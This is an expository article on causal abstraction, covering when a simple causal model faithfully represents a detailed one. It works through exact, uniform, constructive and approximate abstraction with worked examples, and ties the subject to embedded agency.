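# When one causal model faithfully represents another: abstraction and embedded agents

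## Causal models, and agents inside the world they model

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model (the high-level model, or map) faithfully represents a more detailed one (the low-level model, or territory). An economist relies on such a representation when reasoning about interest rates and inflation without tracking every purchase. To be faithful, the simple model must do more than describe the detailed system accurately. Its predictions about what would happen if something were changed must also hold in that system. The subject matters to statistics, the philosophy of science, and the theory of embedded agency, which deals with agents that are physical parts of the world they act on. Such an agent has to plan with a map much smaller than the world, and its plans work only if the map's predictions hold in the world.

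### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, giving its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, and a cut-down version of the grill needs only three variables:

- Knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and someone outside the model sets it.
- Flame = Knob.
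- Meat = Flame, where 0 is raw, 1 rare, 2 medium and 3 well done.

Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal diagram Knob → Flame → Meat. The diagram contains less information than the equations because it shows that Meat depends on Flame but not how.

The encyclopedia's own grill has four more variables: the gas connection, the igniter, the gas level, and whether the meat is on the grill at all. With the gas on, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, its equations collapse into the three above. So the small model is already a map of a larger one, and a good map until somebody disconnects the gas. (The larger model leaves things out as well. It takes for granted that there is oxygen.)

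An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations alone. Suppose the knob is at 3 and somebody forces the flame to low by other means. Then do(Flame=1) replaces "Flame = Knob" with "Flame = 1", so the meat comes out rare. The knob stays at 3 because an intervention can only affect variables downstream of the one it sets. If a cook instead sees a low flame that nobody has forced, she can infer that the knob is at 1.

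A counterfactual concerns what would have happened under an intervention, given what was observed. Working one out takes three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists by their usual names of abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the meat came out well done. In abduction, we use this fact to infer the background conditions, here that the knob was at 3. In action, we perform the intervention, do(Flame=1). In prediction, we solve the altered equations with the background conditions held fixed, and find that the meat would have been rare.

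The first step hardly matters in the grill example. If a model has no randomness and its inputs are known, a counterfactual is just an intervention carried out with those inputs. The two differ when the model has background variables that nobody observes directly, which the literature calls noise.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions therefore come in three kinds, which Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this formalism, arranged in a hierarchy. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining. First-level questions are about what an observation of X reveals about Y, and second-level questions are about what Y will be if one sets X. Third-level questions, in the wording of *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), start from observed values of both X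 and Y and are about what Y would have been had X been set otherwise. A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer those below it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the reverse fails for almost all causal models, so the examples that follow are not unusual.

Observation alone may not determine the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) gives a construction that works with three coins. The coins always land alike, heads half the time, because one falls freely and each of the others copies some coin in the group. There are nine ways to arrange the copying, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. If one coin is forced to tails, every coin that copies it, directly or through another coin, also shows tails, while the rest still land heads half the time. Doing this to each coin in turn identifies the arrangement.

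The gap between doing and imagining is harder to believe in because no experiment closes it. Let U and X be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, with U unobserved. One model sets Y = U, and the other sets Y = X xor U, which is 1 exactly when X and U differ. Each row below is equally likely.

| X | U | Y, if Y = U | The same, had X differed | Y, if Y = X xor U | The same, had X differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
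| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, the four combinations of X and Y are equally likely. Both also give P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/2, because U is a fair coin and xor with a constant either leaves it unchanged or flips it. Setting Y has no effect on X in either model. But if X had been different, Y would always have been the same in the first model and the opposite in the second.

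X could stand for taking a drug and Y for recovering. A controlled trial finds that half the patients recover with the drug and half without it. If Y = U, the drug has no effect, and the same half of patients recover whether or not they take it. If Y = X xor U, the drug cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. Someone who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second. Adding more patients to the trial would not show which case holds because, as Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can re-run the trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared untreated.

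Other models fit the same data as these two, and *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the whole family. With fair coins, let λ be the share of patients who stay ill with or without the drug. Any λ from 0 to 1/2 is compatible with every trial, and the probability that a patient's outcome would have flipped is 1 − 2λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The same ambiguity arises for variables with more than two values. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) compares a system that ignores its input and emits one of n outputs at random with a system that applies a random permutation to its input. Experiments cannot distinguish them, though two different inputs would always have yielded the same output in the first system and never in the second. Emadi calculates that if a system consists of m separate pairs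 like X and Y, each of which may follow either rule, complete knowledge of every intervention on the Xs and Ys still leaves m bits of counterfactual information missing.

All of this depends on U being inaccessible. Anyone who could set U to 0 and X to 1 would see Y = 0 under one rule and Y = 1 under the other. Whether two models count as equivalent therefore depends on which variables people can access and which questions they ask. Similarly, if Y = X xor U in the territory, a map with Y = U passes every test that involves intervening on X and Y but gets every counterfactual about X wrong. We can call the map faithful or unfaithful only after fixing a query class, the set of questions it must answer correctly.

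### Agents with no outside to stand on

In a trial, the experimenter is separate from the patients. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what happens to rational choice when the agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her decision is itself a fact about that environment, and her brain is made of the same material as everything else in it.

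Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is a good formal theory of Alexei. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers. Emmy has no comparable theory. She is an embedded agent, made of the same stuff as her environment, with no fixed boundary between the two. Demski and Garrabrant describe four entangled features of embedded agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and their parts resemble the environment's parts.

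The argument about maps starts from Emmy's size. She is a proper part of her world, so she cannot store a detailed copy of all of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy, and that portion would need to be as large as she is, leaving no room for anything else. However, if the territory repeats itself, a short description can cover all the repetitions without loss. An agent might also know the true laws and initial conditions, which could take up little space, but be unable to work out more than a small part of what follows from them, a possibility Demski and Garrabrant allow for. Neither qualification is much help to someone planning a route across New York, who needs answers about particular streets and cannot store the details of every atom.

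Emmy's limited capacity also undermines the standard account of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence arrives. Many of the guarantees for this procedure assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but none of Emmy's is. Her predictions may still be nearly as good as those of her best hypothesis, but her beliefs can oscillate forever, and her conclusions about causal structure in particular can be wrong. More computing power does not remove the difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if two AIXI agents share a world, that world contains something outside the class of environments that either considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

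An agent that can predict its own actions also has trouble comparing its options. Suppose it is offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it understands its own program well enough to know which it will take. To evaluate the other option by ordinary conditional probability, it must divide by the probability of taking that option, which is zero. Interventions avoid this problem because replacing an equation with a constant is well defined, however unlikely that value was. This is a strong reason for the agent's map to be a causal model, though the agent must still find the right equation to replace.

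### Wentworth's question

In August 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher working on the theory of agency, asked how one causal diagram (the map) can represent another (the territory) so that counterfactual queries on the map correspond to some kind of counterfactual on the territory. He also asked whether it can still do so when the map is itself a sub-diagram of the territory. The second question arises because an embedded agent's map is a physical pattern in a brain or a chip, so its variables are among those of the world it describes.

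In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, from the same year, he sets out what an agent needs at the very least if it is to make a plan on the map, carry it out in the territory, and have the plan work:

1. The map and the territory are both causal models.
2. Counterfactual queries on the map correspond to counterfactuals on the territory.
3. The agent can tell which counterfactuals on the map stand for its own computations and actions.

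The first requirement is needed because a map that recorded only how often the three coins land alike would be accurate but wouldn't help someone about to turn one over. The second is the most important, but its use of "correspond" is loose. The exact theories make it precise by requiring that intervening and then summarising give the same result as summarising and then intervening. "Counterfactual" is loose too. Wentworth's example is asking what would happen if one dropped an apple that one is not going to drop. In Pearl's terms this is a question about doing, and the xor case shows that one could answer all such questions correctly from a map and still get retrospective ones wrong. That may not matter to an agent that only looks ahead, but it matters to one that wants to know whether its last decision was a mistake. The third requirement is needed because even a perfect map is of little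 use to an agent that cannot find itself on it.

Along with this list, Wentworth makes a much larger claim, that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, so solving the second would probably solve the first. By abstraction he means throwing away information while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of the system reliably. He presents the claim as an intuition and doesn't try to prove it. The case is strongest for world-models, where the problem is to work out which questions a small map can answer about a large territory. It is weaker for agents that reason about and modify themselves. Wentworth concedes that some of the problems there have nothing to do with abstraction, though his impression is that those are the easier ones.

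Demski's main worry, in the comments, was about the order of work. Wentworth expects a theory of maps that do not describe themselves to supply the rules for maps that do. Demski thought that self-reference might change what sort of thing a belief is. A map inside the territory can influence what it predicts, so a good one has to be chosen partly for its effects, and a theory that leaves this out may rest on simplifications that later have to be dropped. He also held that a bounded agent's rationality lies in how it improves over time and cannot be judged from a single decision. Wentworth argued that a theory of the single decision should come first, by analogy with cats. People could see that cats pursue goals, and could work out many of those goals, long before anyone knew about the evolutionary process that produced cats. Demski agreed that the simpler setting was worth pursuing for anyone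 making headway in it, but still suspected that they disagreed about more than research priorities.

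## Exact abstraction: intervening and summarising in either order

Wentworth wanted "what would happen if" questions on the map to correspond to such questions about the territory. Two years before he posed his question, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave an exact definition of that correspondence, which later authors made stricter. The paper introduces the definition with an example of a map that failed. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL promotes heart disease while HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the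 total by the same amount and have opposite effects. The question of what would happen if a patient's total cholesterol rose has no true answer unless it specifies which kind rises.

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an exposition of this work for people who study agency, turns the example into the rule that a high-level variable is a good choice if every low-level way of setting it has the same effects. Which effects matter depends on the purpose, so total cholesterol would be a good variable for studying a disease that depended only on the total.

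### The commuting condition

Rubenstein and colleagues give each model, territory and map alike, a set of allowed interventions. Two functions connect the models. The state map τ turns each state of the territory into a state of the map. In the cholesterol case it adds LDL to HDL and copies the heart-disease variable unchanged. The intervention map ω turns each allowed intervention on the territory into an allowed intervention on the map. Because the models may contain noise, an intervention i yields a probability distribution over territory states, P_L under do(i), and applying τ to every state turns this into a distribution over map states. The map is an exact transformation of the territory if, for every allowed i,

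τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i)).

The commuting condition requires that intervening on the territory and then summarising the result (left) gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and then performing it on the map (right). Total cholesterol fails this condition because two diets that fix the total at the same level give different distributions of heart disease, while the map has only one distribution for that level.

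The intervention map must also be surjective and preserve order. Surjective means that every allowed intervention on the map is the translation of at least one intervention on the territory. Otherwise, an agent could form a plan on the map that nothing in the world would carry out. Preserving order means that if one intervention comes before another, their translations keep that relation. One intervention comes before another if the second sets everything the first sets, to the same values, and possibly more.

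The need for the second condition is less obvious, so Rubenstein and colleagues construct cases that violate it. Let X3 = X1 + X2 plus noise, and let the high-level model keep only X3 and the sum S = X1 + X2. Suppose X1 is always 1 and X2 varies. Setting X2 to 0 makes S equal 1, and setting both X1 and X2 to 0 makes S equal 0. If ω translates these interventions as do(S=1) and do(S=0), the equation above holds. But somebody who has already set X2 to 0 can move to the second intervention by also setting X1, whereas in the high-level model they would have to undo do(S=1) before applying do(S=0). Plans with several steps would therefore not carry over. In a second case, X2 is always −X1, so S is 0 without any intervention, and ω translates "do nothing" as do(S=0). The equation can again hold, although the high-level model now represents an undisturbed system as one that somebody has intervened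 on.

Exact transformations compose, so an exact map of an exact map is an exact map of the original territory. An exact transformation can drop variables that affect nothing else, or variables on which no allowed intervention acts, so the small model of the gas grill can leave out the gas connection as long as nobody is going to disconnect it. It can also replace a process with the state it settles into. Suppose that each day X becomes half of yesterday's Z plus 1, and Z becomes half of yesterday's X. The two settle at X = 4/3 and Z = 2/3. The map has the equations X = Z/2 + 1 and Z = X/2, which form a causal loop even though nothing in the territory affects its own past. If somebody holds Z at 0 every day, X settles at 1, as the map predicts.

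### Averages and voters

Averaging is the simplification that best shows where exactness comes from. The territory has causes X1 to Xn and effects Y1 to Ym, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes, Y = AX, where A is the matrix of weights. (Adding noise to each variable doesn't change the argument.) The map keeps only the two averages, X̄ and Ȳ. The allowed interventions set all the Xs at once, all the Ys at once, or both.

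Each column of A contains the weights with which one of the Xs enters the various Ys. Suppose every column has the same sum a, so that each X contributes equally to the total of the Ys. Then Y1 + … + Ym = a(X1 + … + Xn). The right side is a·n·X̄, and dividing by m gives

Ȳ = (an/m) X̄.

The correct coefficient is an/m. Rubenstein and colleagues print it as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern (2018) restate the result correctly in *Abstracting Causal Models*. The table shows two worked cases with n = m = 2 and lists the entries of A row by row.

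| Xs | X̄ | Ys if A = [[1,2],[2,1]] | Ȳ | Ys if A = [[1,2],[1,1]] | Ȳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 4) | 3 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (4, 2) | 3 | (4, 2) | 3 |

The columns of the first matrix both sum to 3, so Ȳ = 3X̄ holds however X̄ is set to 1. The columns of the second sum to 2 and 3, so do(X̄=1) makes Ȳ either 2 or 3, depending on which X is changed. No equation for Ȳ in terms of X̄ can give both results. Adding randomness to the map would not help, because the map would need to give 2 with certainty and also 3 with certainty. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the general problem of maps that merge two values with different downstream effects.

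There are two ways to get a faithful two-variable map when the map of averages fails. One is to choose a better summary of X1 and X2. With the second matrix, the weighted sum W = 2X1 + 3X2 gives Ȳ = W/2 exactly. The other is to keep the averages but require the map to hold in fewer cases. If X1 and X2 were always equal, both without intervention and under every allowed intervention, Ȳ = 2.5X̄ would be exact. That map would fail if someone changed X1 alone.

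Beckers and Halpern use an election to illustrate the choice of interventions. Ninety-nine voters vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The territory has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote, and one for the total. The map replaces the votes with three group totals, G1, G2 and G3, each covering 33 voters, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed, and the map is exact for these.

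Suppose somebody bribes voter 3 to vote in favour. The total G1 can then be anything from 1 to 33, depending on the other 32 voters. Intervening on G1 would fix it at a single number, and not intervening would ignore the extra vote (unless voter 3 was certain to vote in favour anyway). So ω can't map this intervention to anything, and the set of allowed interventions has to exclude it. ω can map an intervention that fixes all 33 votes in the group, because that also fixes G1.

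In the example, the voters within a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, but exactness does not require this. Any division into three blocks of 33 would give an exact map, because the winner depends only on the totals. Similar voters make the description shorter. If they also decide independently, one probability for each group and each choice of advertisements is enough to describe how the group's total is distributed.

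### Matches that come too cheaply

Beckers and Halpern accept the commuting condition but argue that the definition of exact transformation allows pairs of models where nobody would say that one represents the other. Their first objection is that a well-chosen probability distribution can hide differences between the models. Suppose two unrelated models, one of a grill and one of an election, are each certain to be in one particular state, and the only allowed intervention on either is to do nothing. If τ maps every state of the grill to the actual result of the election, the commuting condition holds. It also holds in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

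The problem also arises in less bare settings, such as the drug trial from the previous section. If τ and ω are both the identity, the map Y = U is an exact transformation of the territory Y = X xor U, although it gets every patient's counterfactual wrong. Rubenstein and colleagues mention that they have not discussed counterfactuals, and their definition does not rule out this error.

The second objection is that ω can be chosen freely. Suppose two models each have two binary variables. In the first, X2 copies X1. In the second, X1 and X2 are independent. The allowed interventions on the first model set X1, and those on the second set both variables to the same value. Suppose also that τ is the identity and ω translates do(X1=1) as do(X1=1, X2=1), and likewise for 0. After either intervention both variables have the same value, so the condition holds in both directions. Yet X1 affects X2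 only in the first model. The translation hides this difference by setting X2 directly in the second model to the value it would copy from X1 in the first.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) rejects the first objection. Its framework starts from probabilities and rules for how they change under interventions, with no underlying structural equations, so a standard of abstraction that ignores probabilities makes no sense within it. The framework does remove the cause of the second objection, because a single map between two models also determines how interventions translate. The disagreement over the first objection is about which class of queries the models should answer. Comparing distributions is enough for questions about the effects of interventions, but it loses information needed to answer what would have happened to a particular patient.

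### From uniform transformations to constructive abstractions

To meet the objections, Beckers and Halpern propose a series of stricter definitions. In a uniform transformation, the match may not depend on the choice of probabilities: for every distribution over the territory's background conditions, there must be one over the map's that makes the transformation exact. They prove that this amounts to matching the models case by case (with a technical proviso that there be only countably many allowed interventions). There must be a function that assigns to each background condition u of the territory a background condition u′ of the map, such that, for every allowed intervention i,

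τ(the territory's state given u and i) = the map's state given u′ and ω(i).

The grill and the election fail this test, and so do the two drug models. If U = 0 in the trial, then Y = X and the patient recovers if and only if treated. On the map, treatment never changes anyone's outcome, so no background condition there can represent this patient. A uniform transformation preserves counterfactuals as well as interventions, provided that doing nothing is an allowed intervention and translates as doing nothing. This is because an observation narrows down the background conditions in both models alike, and the same intervention then gives the same result.

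The next definition, τ-abstraction, removes the free choice of ω by computing it from τ. To translate an intervention, one applies τ to every state of the territory compatible with it, including those the equations would never produce. If the result is exactly the set of map states in which certain variables have certain values and the rest are free, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation. In the election, fixing 33 votes so that 20 are in favour fixes G1 at 20 and leaves everything else free, so it translates to do(G1=20). Fixing voter 3's vote in favour rules out G1 = 0 but doesn't determine G1, so it has no translation. The choice of summary now excludes interventions on single voters without a separate decision.

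With the translation fixed, neither the model in which X2 copies X1 nor the one in which they are independent is still an abstraction of the other, because if τ leaves every state unchanged, ω must leave every intervention unchanged. A τ-abstraction must also have a surjective τ, so that every state of the map represents some state of the territory. Beckers and Halpern add this requirement because a map could otherwise contain an extra switch that τ always sets to on, and the map's equations for when the switch is off could then be anything.

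A strong abstraction drops the list of allowed interventions and uses every intervention on the territory that has a translation. These translations must include every possible intervention on the map. Useful maps can fail this requirement. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels and a map with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers can never differ by more than 2,500. An intervention can set both numbers by setting all the pixels in both halves, but no intervention sets one and leaves the other completely free.

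Another of their examples fails for a different reason. The territory has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the map has its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Fixing the mass leaves v and h free, so both energies can still take any value, and the rule translates "set the mass" as "do nothing". But changing the mass while velocity and height stay the same does change the energies. The map is a τ-abstraction if the only interventions allowed set all three quantities together, but it cannot be a strong τ-abstraction.

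The last kind is constructive abstraction, a strong abstraction in which each map variable is computed from its own separate group of territory variables. A leftover group may contain variables that the map ignores. The election example qualifies once interventions on whole groups are included, because G1 is computed from the first 33 votes, G2 from the next 33, and so on. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice. They also count the averages as constructive, but their rule, read literally, seems to allow this only if the variables have bounded ranges. If the Xs can be any real number, fixing X1 alone still leaves the average free to take any value, so the rule translates that intervention as doing nothing, the same problem as in the mass example.

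### Does each map variable need its own part of the territory?

In a constructive abstraction, the low-level variables are divided into separate groups, and each high-level variable summarises one group. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction that "perhaps satisfies a few minor technical conditions" is constructive, but they had no proof and did not list the conditions. If the conjecture is right, an agent with a strong abstraction of its world can always identify the part of the world that each variable in its model represents.

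Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, thought it was probably wrong because of fluids. One can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of each particle, or by the density of mass and momentum at each place, and the two descriptions contain the same information. A fluid model is constructive relative to the density description, because each of its variables summarises the densities in its own region. It is not constructive relative to the particle description, because particles move, and which of them make up the density at a given place depends on where they are. A grouping of the territory's variables that is fixed in advance cannot account for this.

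In the comments on the article, a reader working with Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher of causation, asked for the details. This reader had also expected the conjecture to be false, but each attempted counterexample either was not a strong abstraction or contained a causal loop. Wentworth then withdrew his own counterexample. He concluded that the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particles, which made him think that τ-abstraction applies considerably less widely than he had assumed at first.

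Wentworth offered a replacement. In the territory, X1 to Xn follow any causal model, σ is a random rearrangement of the numbers 1 to n, and each Yi is computed from X_σ(i) and an independent noise term. The map has the same Xs and variables Z1 to Zn, with each Zi computed from Xi and noise. The function τ obtains the Zs by using σ to put the Ys back in order. Setting a Z requires fixing σ at some value and then setting the appropriate Y. Every Z depends on σ, so the Zs do not have separate groups of territory variables. He was fairly confident that this is a strong abstraction and invited readers to look for a flaw.

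There is a small gap here. Fixing σ in the territory corresponds to doing nothing on the map, but each noise term in the territory belongs to a Y, so changing σ changes which noise term each X is combined with. The distribution stays the same because the noise terms are identically distributed, but the individual outcomes change, and uniform transformation and all the stronger definitions require those outcomes to match case by case.

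Removing the noise fixes the problem. In the detailed model, let X1 and X2 be two bits and S a switch. When S is off, Y1 copies X1 and Y2 copies X2. When S is on, Y1 copies X2 and Y2 copies X1. The map has the variables X1, X2, Z1 and Z2, with Z1 = X1 and Z2 = X2, and τ takes Z1 from whichever Y is connected to X1 and Z2 from the other. Flipping only the switch changes nothing on the map. Setting Z1 corresponds to fixing the switch and setting the Y that it connects to X1. Setting a single Y while leaving the switch free has no counterpart on the map, because it would fix one of the Zs without determining which. Every intervention on the map has a counterpart in the detailed model, and the two models agree under all corresponding interventions for all values of X1, X2 and S, so this is a strong abstraction. It is not constructive, because both Zs depend on the switch and on both Ys.

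No other choice of τ would make it constructive either. Only the Ys respond to other variables, so Z1 and Z2 would have to be assigned one Y each. Whichever groups we then chose as their causes, one of the Zs would not respond to its cause under some background condition.

So the conjecture is false without side conditions. It remains open whether some reasonable condition excludes cases like this one. Such a condition would have to be more than a technicality, because variables whose connections depend on the state of the system are common. The fluid has such variables, although it fails as a counterexample. Wentworth had suggested another remedy, letting the grouping depend on the territory's state. That would admit the switch, and he knew of no counterexample to this weaker conjecture.

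Published work has not settled the matter so directly. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) claims that some strong abstractions are not constructive. In its example, the map's variables correspond to directions in a plane that do not line up with the plane's axes, as when the territory has X1 and X2 and the map has their sum and difference. To change the sum without changing the difference, one must shift X1 and X2 by equal amounts from their current values. An ordinary intervention cannot do this because it replaces an equation with a constant. Beckers and Halpern's definition of strong abstraction requires a territory intervention for every map intervention, so the example does not satisfy it and is not a counterexample to their conjecture.

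Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, handle such cases by allowing more interventions. They redescribe the territory in new coordinates, here the sum and the difference, perform an ordinary intervention on those coordinates, and translate the result back into X1 and X2. They prove that the resulting maps are strong abstractions in a correspondingly wider sense, and the variables in these maps need not correspond to separate groups of variables in the territory. Whether strong abstractions have to be constructive therefore depends partly on what an agent can do to the territory. An agent that can only set variables to fixed values has fewer faithful maps available than one that can shift several variables together.

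### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Lorenz and Tull restate the whole subject in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A category consists of objects and processes that lead from one object to another and can be chained together. A functor maps one category to another and preserves the chaining. Lorenz and Tull define a causal model as a functor that takes a bare causal diagram and assigns a set of values to each variable and a process to each equation. Each process turns values of the causes into values, or probabilities, of the effect.

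Questions put to a model are processes as well. "Who wins if the first group's total is set to a given number?" takes a number as input and returns a winner. An abstraction supplies a τ for each kind of input and output, and pairs each query on the map, Q_H, with a query on the territory, Q_L, so that

τ after Q_L = Q_H after τ.

In the election, one can fix 33 particular votes in the territory, let the election run and summarise the result. Or one can first add up the 33 votes and set G1 to their sum on the map. Both routes give the same winner because only totals affect the outcome. A family of functions that satisfies this equation for every process is called a natural transformation. The equation is the commuting condition again, so the restatement doesn't change what faithfulness is.

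It does clarify how the earlier definitions relate. An exact transformation starts from particular interventions on the territory, such as fixing the first 33 votes at particular values, and translates them upwards. Lorenz and Tull show that constructive abstraction is more naturally a translation downwards, which takes the query "set G1 to something" to the query "set the first 33 votes to something" without specifying any values. Filling in the values yields an upward translation, so every constructive abstraction is also an exact transformation. The reverse need not hold, because a translation of individual interventions may follow no general pattern.

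The same equation also covers other kinds of query, such as counterfactual queries. These run several versions of a model with the same background conditions but a different intervention in each, and return all the results together. For the two drug models, such a query returns a patient's outcome with and without treatment. The two models give different results, so no natural transformation over these queries can connect them while leaving the variables unchanged. Lorenz and Tull also consider models made of quantum circuits, for which a classical causal model might serve as the high-level model.

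Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the models' results on whole queries, while mechanism-level abstraction also pairs each equation of the high-level model with a specific arrangement of low-level mechanisms and requires the commuting condition to hold for each pair. In the simplest case, τ changes nothing, and each high-level equation is a label for the low-level mechanisms that compute it. They leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this standard. They also note that Englberger and Dhami had independently arrived at natural transformations, and that the definition in that earlier paper, once corrected, is the mechanism-level one.

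Englberger and Dhami distinguish two justifications for merging values of a variable. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and a map merges some of B's values. The merge can be justified because the merged values have the same effect on C, which is the condition the averages failed. It can also be justified because the mix of values within each merged class stays the same whatever A does. Total cholesterol could meet this second condition. If the split between LDL and HDL at any given total were the same on every diet, the total would be enough to predict each diet's effect on heart disease, even though LDL and HDL would still have opposite effects. This weaker kind of faithfulness is enough for an agent that can only act on the diet, but not for one with a drug that raises HDL alone.

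In their framework, the diagrams that can be maps of a given diagram are those made by merging or deleting its variables, except that one may not delete a variable that directly affects two others, since those two would then vary together for no visible reason. Rubenstein and colleagues allow such deletions because they let the map's noise terms depend on one another. Merging can also rule out an exact map. In a chain from X1 to X2 to X3, merging X1 and X3 produces a variable that is both a cause and an effect of X2, so no loop-free map with this grouping can be exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures how far the two sides of the commuting condition differ, and it includes a case with this grouping in which a loop-free map can still be approximately right.

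## Approximate abstraction: answering chosen questions well enough

Steven Byrnes, a physicist, and Wentworth discussed a circuit in which it is unclear whether voltage causes current or current causes voltage. A 1 kΩ resistor connected to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 V carries 1 mA. If the supply instead holds the current at 1 mA, the resistor has 1 V across it. The readings are identical, and Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) holds in both circuits. But with a 2 kΩ resistor, the current falls to 0.5 mA in the first circuit, while the voltage rises to 2 V in the second. The causal arrow therefore runs from voltage to current with the voltage supply, and the other way with the current supply.

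The power supply determines which causal arrow is right, but this matters only to someone who asks what happens when the resistor changes. Someone who will never change the circuit can use Ohm's law without any arrows. On Wentworth's view, whoever makes the model chooses which questions to ask, but the world determines the answers.

A reader objected that the map-maker also chooses what counts as an intervention. We would naturally count "turn the knob on the current supply", but we could instead count "turn the knob until the voltage is 10 V", which requires 5 mA with a 2 kΩ resistor and 2.5 mA with a 4 kΩ one. If we allow only interventions of the second kind, changing the resistor changes the current but not the voltage, so the arrow runs from voltage to current even though the supply controls the current. Wentworth thought this a solid objection, but replied that hitting the desired voltage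 every time requires either a remarkable coincidence or a control system, and he suspected that the control system would have to contain a model of the circuit. Simply turning a knob requires neither, and an animal could do it by accident.

The exact theories already let whoever defines the map choose which interventions count. One can relax them further by allowing the map to be slightly wrong, or to be right about only some kinds of question.

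### Measuring the error

The running example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* is a model of El Niño that Chalupka and colleagues learned from climate data. The territory consists of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. The map has one variable summarising the winds and another summarising the temperatures, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The map's predictions are close to the actual outcomes but not exact, as with most scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful.

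To measure the error, we take a background condition u and an allowed intervention i, and compare the two sides of the commuting condition. Both are states of the map, so we need a distance d between such states. The map is an approximate abstraction with error α if

d(τ(territory's state given u and i), map's state given u′ and ω(i)) ≤ α

for every u and i. Here u′ is the map's counterpart of u, and we choose these counterparts so as to make the largest distance as small as possible. If α is 0, the map is an exact τ-abstraction.

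The user chooses the distance d. A researcher who doesn't care about height can give it a weight of zero, so that mistakes about height don't add to the map's error. Choosing weights is one way to build a query class into the definition. The distance also compares predictions rather than diagrams. An older and simpler method counts the arrows on which two diagrams disagree, but one wrong arrow can ruin every prediction or make almost no difference.

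In the averages example from the previous section, Y1 = X1 + 2X2 and Y2 = X1 + X2, so Ȳ = X1 + 1.5X2, and no map from X̄ to Ȳ is exact. Suppose an agent uses the map Ȳ = 2.5X̄. Its prediction is 1.25X1 + 1.25X2, which differs from the true value of Ȳ by a quarter of the gap between X1 and X2. If the Xs cannot be negative and the agent can set X̄ anywhere from 0 to 1, the largest possible gap is 2, so the worst-case error is 0.5.

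The worst-case error can be misleading when it comes from a low-level intervention that nobody would use. For example, you could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody heats a room that way, and a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore adds an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a given high-level intervention. For each high-level intervention, we average the error over these ways and over the background conditions, then we take the largest of these averages.

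Suppose the agent spreads its effort evenly 80% of the time, and otherwise puts it all into X1 or all into X2 with equal probability. The table shows what happens when the agent sets X̄ to 1.

| X1, X2 | Probability | Ȳ in the territory | Ȳ on the map | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

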